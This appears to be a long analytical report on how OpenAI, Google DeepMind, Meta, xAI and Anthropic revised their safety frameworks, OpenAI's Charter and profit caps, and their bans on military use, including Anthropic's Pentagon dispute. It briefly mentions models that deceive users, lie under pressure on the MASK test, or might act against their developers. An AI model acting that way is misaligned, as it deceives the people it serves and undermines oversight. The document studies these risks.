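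OpenAI also had a commercial reason, since few businesses want an agent that deceives them. The delay was short, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

These decisions fit poorly with what critics inferred from the 2025 revision. OpenAI had a clause that might have let it lower its safeguards because of a competitor, but it did not invoke that clause in any of its posts about Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed down first, while Anthropic maintained that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Axios also observed that neither company was stopping, and that all the leading developers had settled on the milder word "pacing". The 2025 text was a poor guide to whether OpenAI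 would pause, but a better guide to how it would do so, since the company decided the length and conditions of the pause for itself.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind was the first of the four to make its safeguards depend on what other developers do. The original version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biological threats, cybersecurity and AI research. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take further steps such as more precise testing. The framework also described several levels of protection against theft of a model's weights, but deferred deciding which dangerous abilities called for which level.

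In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each threshold. It addressed this advice to the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This competitor clause is looser than OpenAI's because Google DeepMind did not promise to confirm that a rival was less careful, to announce an adjustment or to remain more careful than that rival.

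The argument for the condition is good when the risk is theft. If two companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs only one, so expensive security at one company achieves little if the other is poorly protected. The argument is much less convincing for a model that might act against its developer, because supervising that model reduces the danger whatever competitors do. Version 2.0 both made the company's response conditional and introduced an approach to this second risk.

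In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework five months earlier. The two categories aren't identical, but they overlap, and Google DeepMind included its category under a similar standard of severity. This weakens OpenAI's case that persuasion does not belong in a framework about severe harm.

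By Zhu's count, the next revision, version 3.1, tightened more commitments than it loosened, but the AI Safety Index asked the company to reverse its changes on pausing. Both assessments can be right, because one condition about competitors can affect many other commitments.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, had the simplest rules. Meta would stop developing a model with critical risk and would not release one with high risk. Staff were to add safeguards to a high-risk model until the risk was moderate, and Meta could then release it. Meta's later change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" is therefore less of a reversal than it looks, because Meta, like OpenAI, had always allowed itself to release a dangerous model once it was safe enough. But Meta did give up its default of withholding the model and the named level to which the risk had to fall.

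The change matters more at Meta because it has published the weights of many of its models. Refusals and monitoring help prevent misuse of a model that runs on Meta's own computers, but someone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals and run the model where Meta cannot see it. The "mitigations" could therefore offer very little protection unless Meta also limits how it releases the model.

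xAI published its first full policy in August 2025, after missing its own deadline in May. METR noted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most other developers. Numbers ought to make a policy easier to enforce, and in one respect they did. The August policy set a limit for releasing a model: it had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly say false things under pressure. Anyone can check a figure like that, but a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" has the opposite fault, since it could turn out to be demanding but nobody outside the company can tell.

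xAI is also the only one of the four whose main change was from having no finished policy to having one. The missed deadline is evidence that the work had a low priority in early 2025, but the company has kept revising the policy since.

### Convergence and divergence

The companies' frameworks became most alike in how they account for competitors' actions. Anthropic widened its exception for such actions in October 2024, Google DeepMind published a similar condition in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April. In 2026, Anthropic turned its most expensive security requirement into a recommendation for the industry, as Google DeepMind had done a year earlier.

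OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that it drew on Meta's framework for its five criteria for choosing risks, and that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's policy. Companies that read each other's frameworks will copy convenient exceptions as well as good ideas, so similar edits at several companies are weaker evidence of separate changes in strategy than the number of edits suggests.

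OpenAI and Meta also moved from fixed limits toward judging whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI dropped its "medium" risk ceiling, and Meta dropped its "Do not release" rule. This approach suits models that would be dangerous without safeguards but that companies still intend to sell. It also makes it harder to prove that a company broke its promise.

The companies differ most on persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework and Google DeepMind added to its own in a similar form. The table lists the main changes, using "mixed" for revisions that improved a commitment in one way and weakened it in another.

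| Company | Date | Before | After | Direction | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Release only if risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mixed | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | High persuasive ability blocks release until safeguards reduce the risk | No persuasion category | Weaker | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | No exception for competitors | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them, under stated conditions | Weaker | Yes, though the announcement understates its scope |
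| OpenAI | April 2025 | No separate report on safeguards | Safeguards Reports | Stronger | Yes |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning mentioned only for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Weaker | No |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Weaker | No |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Critical cyber ability means exploiting flaws in all software | Many well-protected critical systems are enough | Stronger | No |
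| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Security levels not matched to thresholds | A recommended level for each threshold | Mixed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | No condition about other developers | Adoption may depend on what others do | Weaker | In the published new version |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | No threshold for manipulation | Threshold for harmful manipulation | Stronger | Yes |
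| Meta | 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | "Deploy with mitigations" | Weaker | Yes, in the changelog |
| xAI | August 2025 | Draft, with a final version due by 10 May | Full policy with numerical limits | Stronger, but late | Yes |

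## Case history: OpenAI's Charter and promises to share the benefits

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, more than five years before any AI company had a safety framework. Much of the Charter concerns who should benefit from AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) shows from an archived copy that the text has not changed since at least March 2019. Over the same period, OpenAI replaced nearly all the financial arrangements that were supposed to back its promises to share the benefits.

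### What OpenAI promised in 2018

In the Charter, OpenAI commits to using its influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI also says its primary fiduciary duty (an obligation to put another party's interests ahead of its own) is to humanity. Because it expects to need a lot of money, it promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could get in the way of broad benefit.

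The Charter's most unusual promise is to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that late in AGI's development, competition would leave no time for safety precautions, so it promised to step aside if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The competitor clauses in safety frameworks, by contrast, let a company lower its safeguards because a rival is careless.

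OpenAI left itself a lot of discretion. It decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close that rival is, and the promise applies only to a project that is likely to succeed "before we do", so OpenAI never has to step aside while it believes it is in the lead. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, some rivals were probably within two years of AGI too, but OpenAI could still have said that none of them was ahead.

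### How "Our principles" differs

On 26 April 2026, Altman published five principles under the headings democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They overlap with the Charter but leave out several of its promises.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | OpenAI will use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all | OpenAI aims to put general AI in as many people's hands as possible |
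| Concentration of power | OpenAI will avoid enabling uses that unduly concentrate power | OpenAI will resist the technology's potential to concentrate power |
| Primary duty | To humanity | Not mentioned |
| Conflicts of interest | OpenAI will act to minimise them | Not mentioned |
| Safer rivals | OpenAI will stop competing and start assisting | OpenAI expects to need to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects at times |
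| Changes to the principles | Not mentioned | OpenAI will be open about when, how and why they change |

OpenAI's language about rivals changed from a commitment ("we commit") to a forecast ("we expect there will be periods" of collaboration). But under the new wording, OpenAI might wait even if no single rival was ahead of it, which the old promise did not cover. Altman writes that the collaboration would be to make sure serious safety problems are solved "before proceeding further with our work".

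The new principles also treat sharing the benefits mainly as a matter of access. Altman expects people to create value for themselves once they have easy-to-use AI with plenty of computing power behind it, and suggests that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can take part. That leaves much of the distribution to governments. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), from the German technology site heise, noted the shift from AGI toward power and prosperity and suggested that the stand against concentrated power could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

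### Whether OpenAI deleted the promise to step aside

OpenAI's Charter stayed online after the company published its new principles, although some readers took the principles as a replacement for it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two texts under a heading that said OpenAI "will no longer step aside". In September, more than four months after the new principles came out, Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's site, including its promise to assist a rival. The copy in the policy archive AGORA has the same wording as OpenAI's page.

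OpenAI wasn't free to remove the Charter. Its October 2025 restructuring created a new for-profit company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose board must consider the public as well as shareholders. The agreement OpenAI signed at the time, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), requires the PBC to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware secured a similar commitment, according to its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

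OpenAI has to publish the Charter, so its presence on the website is poor evidence that the company still intends to keep every promise in it. Under the agreements, California must get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's legal mission, but the notice rule doesn't mention edits to the Charter. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise to step aside would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

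OpenAI has not made clear whether the Charter or the 2026 text governs. It describes the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission" and the 2026 text as "the principles that guide our work", and the 2026 text does not mention the Charter. OpenAI's public policy agenda refers to "our mission and our principles" without specifying which document it means. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published another statement of its core beliefs, *People must remain in control of the future*, which credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, whereas in the Charter the company worried about competition becoming a race.

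Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had given little public indication of how it regards the promise, and asked the company to explain its position in its first annual report on its mission. OpenAI left the promise out of its newer principles but did not delete it. If OpenAI no longer intends to keep the promise, it has not yet given the explanation that Altman promised for such changes.

### The cap on investors' returns

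OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which cannot sell shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and limited how much investors could earn from it. Ebrahim, in an article carried by Claims Journal, writes that Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment. Profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

An investor that put in $10 million under a 100-fold cap could receive at most $1 billion. It would keep all of a $400 million share of the profits, but if its share came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the $2 billion above the cap. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. It was meant for that situation, because a company that built AGI might earn far more than any investor needed as an incentive.

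The same multiple on Microsoft's first $1 billion would be $100 billion. This is hard to reconcile with a report in The Information, quoted by Willison, that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to about $100 billion in total. Microsoft may have had a lower cap, or the two figures may cover different investments. OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps when it removed them, according to Not For Private Gain, so outsiders can't calculate exactly what the nonprofit gave up.

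In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a business with ordinary shares and no caps on investors' returns. In December it proposed creating a public benefit corporation that would "run and control" OpenAI's operations, while a separate nonprofit worked on health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, but still intended to remove the caps. OpenAI (2025) also defended itself in a letter to California's attorney general, writing that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October. The table draws on the comparison by Not For Private Gain.

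| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2% | Reportedly $30 billion, or roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Profits above the caps | All go to the nonprofit | No caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit's control | Direct control of the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
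| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No role for the nonprofit | No role beyond its general powers |

### Whether the nonprofit came out ahead

The nonprofit went from a stake of about 2% to one of 26%, but lost its claim to everything above the caps. Whether it gained overall depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the old caps had limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. The nonprofit would have received all of the profit beyond that, rather than 26% of it.

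If OpenAI made $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received $10 billion (2%) under the old structure and would receive $130 billion (26%) under the new one. If OpenAI made $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old structure and would receive $2.6 trillion under the new one. The two structures pay the nonprofit the same amount if OpenAI makes about $1.35 trillion. The real caps would give different figures but the same pattern. The new structure gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI becomes an ordinarily successful technology giant, and less if AGI makes it far richer than that.

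The nonprofit's right to extra shares makes the loss smaller. It will receive an undisclosed number of them if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would make the company worth around $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution. The concern is reasonable because a committee of the same nonprofit decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

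The nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that owning shares lets the nonprofit start spending sooner than it could have under the caps. The nonprofit has spent slowly so far. OpenAI announced $25 billion in commitments for health and for technical work on AI resilience, without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about half a percent of its stake, while a private foundation would have to spend 5%. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the slow pace does not prove that the nonprofit is reluctant to give. That explanation will get weaker if OpenAI goes public. It filed preliminary paperwork to do so in June, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

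### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general did not restore the caps or the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Most of the 20 concessions they secured concern control of the company. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice:

- the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, through special Class N shares;
- on safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests;
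- the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it;
- the company must give the nonprofit the research, technology and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge;
- the company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The Class N shares are separate from the 26% stake. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its whole stake and still control the board. It could therefore sell shares to fund its charitable work without losing that control. But the nonprofit's own board can also choose to give up the Class N shares, which would end its control.

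The main weakness is that most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board alone, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum, since it left nine of eleven directors on both boards. Other shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

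### The clause about Microsoft and AGI

Besides capping investors' profits, OpenAI had a clause limiting what Microsoft could use. When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019, it wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit could then decide what to do with AGI, including whether to keep it off the market.

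A contract whose terms depend on AGI needs a way to tell when AGI exists, and the Charter's definition is open to dispute. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This test makes more sense as protection for investors than as a measure of whether a machine can outperform people at most work. Under it, the nonprofit could not take AGI back until OpenAI was able to pay investors in full. A very popular product might meet the test without being AGI, and OpenAI might build AGI but fail the test by giving it away. By adding this condition to its promise to humanity, OpenAI put Microsoft's interests first.

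In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the process for declaring AGI to require that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the verification process had not changed.

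Two months later, on 27 April, the two companies announced new terms. Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total limit. Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. They were probably right, although the phrase itself applies only to the payments.

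The clause had already lost much of its original purpose by then. Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025 that Microsoft's rights no longer excluded AGI, so the nonprofit had lost the option of keeping AGI out of commercial use. For anyone who had relied on the promise, the October restructuring mattered more than the April terms, which got more attention and came out the day after "Our principles". The April deal also gave OpenAI the freedom it wanted to license its technology to others, because the licence became non-exclusive.

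### What came out at the Musk trial

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning OpenAI's founding mission and profiting from the change. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

Musk acknowledged in testimony that no contract set terms for his donation to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He had relied on his understanding of the mission and on OpenAI's corporate charter, the legal document that established it as a nonprofit.

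Other testimony concerned the powers the nonprofit kept. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. This is some of the best evidence that the committee has influence, though the public does not know which models it delayed or why. Less reassuringly, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The agreements with the attorneys general give the nonprofit a larger role than that.

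The trial also produced documents about conflicts of interest, which OpenAI had promised in the Charter to "diligently" minimise, in wording that never changed. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo all had personal stakes in Cerebras. Altman held more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI. These holdings do not prove that anyone put private gain first, since a director can own a stake and stay out of the decision, but they are hard to reconcile with the Charter's promise.

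On 18 May, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Their decision was unanimous but advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, and they did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

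OpenAI won the case, but the result is not evidence that it kept its promises. The finding that Musk missed the deadline to sue is slightly more informative, because it implies that he could have brought his complaint more than three years before he sued in 2024, long before OpenAI removed the profit caps.

### Promises at xAI and Anthropic

Musk's own AI company, xAI, also loosened its formal ties to the public interest when it dropped its original status as a public benefit corporation. The duty it gave up was fairly weak, because the board of such a company decides how to weigh the public's interests against shareholders'. The change is still informative, since keeping the status would have been little burden to xAI. Nobody had the bargaining power over xAI that the attorneys general had over OpenAI, which needed their consent because it held charitable assets.

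Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company, which could be a very large sum. Unlike OpenAI's profit cap, the pledge can benefit others even if the company never makes extraordinary profits. But it doesn't limit what other shareholders can earn or give the public any say over AGI, and the founders can choose the causes. The pledge is good evidence of what the founders intend to do with their money, but weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave.

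### Abandoning the mission or paying for it

OpenAI's defenders can point to the Charter, in which the company anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources". The restructuring did bring in money. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months later. If OpenAI needed that kind of funding to stay at the frontier, keeping the caps might have left the nonprofit with a claim on profits that OpenAI never made.

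Critics reply that the money was supposed to be only a means. Not For Private Gain called the final structure "a substantial improvement" on the 2024 proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission, and criticized the shift of commercial goals "from means to end". Ebrahim goes further in Claims Journal, arguing that the board has apparently abandoned its safety mission. He prefers the example of Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer that became a business in 1992. Regulators required 80% of its equity to go to a charitable foundation. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had already promised much of its future profit to investors before it restructured, but it shows that a regulator could ask for more than 26%.

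The need for money explains the end of the profit caps well, because investors had made removing the caps a condition of funding. It probably also explains why the nonprofit lost its right to AGI, since few people would buy shares in a company that might have to withhold its most valuable product. But this explanation supports much of the critics' case. OpenAI gave up the promises that would have cost investors the most if it built AGI, and it had made those promises for that situation.

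The revisions are strong evidence that OpenAI's strategy for sharing the benefits has changed. It once planned to limit private profit and keep AGI under a nonprofit's control, but now relies on the nonprofit's large shareholding, charitable grants and wide access to its products. The revisions are weaker evidence that its leaders stopped caring about the mission, because people who sincerely believed that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier could have made the same changes. The nonprofit's use of its remaining powers would be a better test of the leaders' commitment, especially if it had to block a release worth billions to shareholders.

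## Case history: bans on military use

Whereas the pressure on OpenAI's profit caps came from investors, the pressure on bans against military work came partly from the US government, a customer that can pay well and punish a supplier that refuses its terms. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their bans. Anthropic also loosened its ban, but in February 2026 it refused to give up its last two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude.

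### Three broad bans

| | OpenAI, January 2024 | Meta, November 2024 | Google, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Usage policy bans "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | Licence terms for the Llama models ban military and warfare uses | AI Principles list applications Google will not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms |
| After | Users may not harm themselves or others, for example by using the service to "develop or use weapons" | Same ban, with an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors, and for close allies | No list; Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |
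| Disclosure | Described as a rewrite for clarity | Announced | New principles announced, without drawing attention to the missing list |
| Reason given | Some national security uses fit OpenAI's mission | American models should support the security of the US and its allies | Democracies should lead in AI |

OpenAI explained why it had deleted the words "military and warfare" from its policy only after The Intercept, a news site, reported the change. That makes the deletion a silent revision, even though OpenAI had told users that the policy was new. OpenAI also said it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old wording arguably ruled out that work, so the deletion made the policy match what the company was doing.

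Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the timing, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. She also called the remaining language vague, which is the more lasting objection. An analyst who asks a model to summarise intelligence reports for a strike is not obviously using a weapon, and OpenAI now has to decide whether this counts as harming others, a question that did not arise under the old ban.

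Meta left its general ban in place, so someone comparing the licence before and after the announcement could have missed the change. The ban was also hard to enforce. A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older Llama model, which anyone could download. The exception mostly affected customers who would have obeyed the ban.

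Google wrote its list in 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The list lasted almost seven years, the longest of the three, and its removal was the clearest reversal.

An innocent explanation for all three revisions is that a ban on all military work also rules out harmless work, such as defending a hospital's network. This explains Meta's exception and OpenAI's deletion better than it explains Google's revision, because Google's list had never banned all military work. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Google each had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

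### Anthropic's public ban and private exceptions

Anthropic also had a broad ban at first. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), customers could not design, market, help distribute or "utilize" weapons, and businesses could not use Claude for "battlefield management applications".

The next version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), exists in two archived copies with different text but the same effective date, 6 June 2024. Only the second copy has a paragraph that lets Anthropic "tailor use restrictions" in contracts with some government customers to their mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. The 2026 versions also have the paragraph, so Anthropic presumably added it after 6 June without changing the date.

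Anthropic did announce the exceptions themselves, in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. The company said selected agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as giving early warning of military activity. It said its other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons". But the 2024 policy no longer mentioned using weapons, only producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing them, though it still banned help with acts of violence.

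The public has never been able to see the full extent of the exceptions. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, an undated help page, gives foreign intelligence analysis as its only example and limits the exceptions to models at the ASL-2 safety level. Anthropic first activated the next level up in May 2025. Yet by February 2026 the military was using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Either the help page was out of date or Anthropic had agreed to other terms for that work. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* notes that Anthropic has no public mechanism for disclosing the exceptions it grants.

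Anthropic had therefore done in private contracts much of what OpenAI did in public. Unlike OpenAI, it kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Those phrases come from a later court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had signed its own $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the language.

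Amodei refused on 26 February, for a different reason in each case. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly on practical grounds. He wrote that they "may prove critical" to national defence one day, but that current models are too unreliable and the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to improve them. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit as models improve without breaking its word.

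The objection to mass domestic surveillance was on principle, and it directly challenged the word "lawful". The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population at once. Amodei argued that this is legal only because the law has not caught up.

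The Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It had also threatened to force the company to drop the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

### The designation and the courts

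The Pentagon carried out the second threat. Hegseth announced the designation on X and made it formal on 3 March. Three days later, his department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The designation excludes a supplier from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. Hegseth had implied a broader ban, under which military contractors could not do business with Anthropic at all. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that he had no legal authority to impose such a ban, and that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

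Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that the government wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it (Fortune, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

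The ruling did not end the exclusion. On 3 September a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington had declined in April to pause the other designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by the law.

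Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won on one law and lost on the other, and the exclusion remains in force.

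The appeals ruling could affect other companies' promises. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. If a dispute over usage limits can get a company excluded, a company that hopes for defence work has a reason to remove its limits before anyone asks, or never to publish them.

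### What the November 2026 policy changed

Anthropic published a new usage policy on 8 October, while the dispute was still in court, and the policy took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications based partly on misuse the company had seen in weapons development and surveillance.

| Subject | During the dispute, spring 2026 | From 12 November 2026 |
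|---|---|---|
| Making weapons | No producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring them | Also no developing or testing them |
| Operating weapons | No explicit rule in the weapons section | No software for operating them, including "targeting, fire control, or engagement" |
| Drones and autonomous platforms | Covered only by a general ban on weaponisation | No integrating weapons onto them |
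| Government contracts | Anthropic may tailor the restrictions | Same wording |

The spring wording on weapons comes from a stored copy in ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development*. In an automated summary, ConductAtlas misleadingly reported that the November policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development", although the service's earlier copy already contained such a ban.

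For ordinary customers, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) is stricter about weapons than the version it replaced. It also bans tracking people without their consent "through analysis of previously collected data". The 2024 policy did not mention this practice, which is close to the one Amodei described. But the paragraph on government contracts is unchanged, so Anthropic could still agree to exempt the Pentagon from any of these restrictions. In the new policy, Anthropic neither accepted the Pentagon's demand nor publicly promised to keep the two contractual limits in every government contract.

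### Whether democracies should have these tools

Google, Meta and Anthropic all argue that democracies need AI at least as good as their adversaries'. Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. He also accepts that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. The companies have a strong argument against banning all military use, because a company that refuses all such work leaves it to competitors or hostile states and has no say in how they do it.

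Critics can accept the need for good tools and still object to what OpenAI and Google did. That need is a reason to replace a broad ban with a narrow one, but not to make the narrow ban vague or leave it out. Anthropic, for example, supplied the military for well over a year under contracts with two specific limits, which by its own account had not affected a single mission.

The Pentagon can reasonably answer that elected legislators should decide what surveillance is acceptable. If the law is out of date, Congress can change it, and a supplier's contract is a poor substitute. A commander may also worry about depending on a company that could object in the middle of an operation, although Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Amodei agreed it was free to do, but much weaker reasons to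 label Anthropic a security risk.

### Why a costly test is better evidence

A limit on military use that nobody has challenged is weak evidence of a company's intentions, as is a pause commitment whose condition has not been met. The company's response to pressure is better evidence, because a company that doesn't mean its promise is more likely to give in.

Some invented figures show how much an observer can learn when a company's limit on military use is tested. Suppose the observer thinks the company is equally likely to be committed to the limit or only to find it convenient. If nobody tests the limit, both kinds of company keep it, so the observer's estimate that the company is committed should stay at 50%. Now suppose a powerful customer demands that the company drop the limit, and that a committed company would refuse 90% of the time but an uncommitted one only 20% of the time. If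 the company refuses, the observer should raise that estimate to about 82%.

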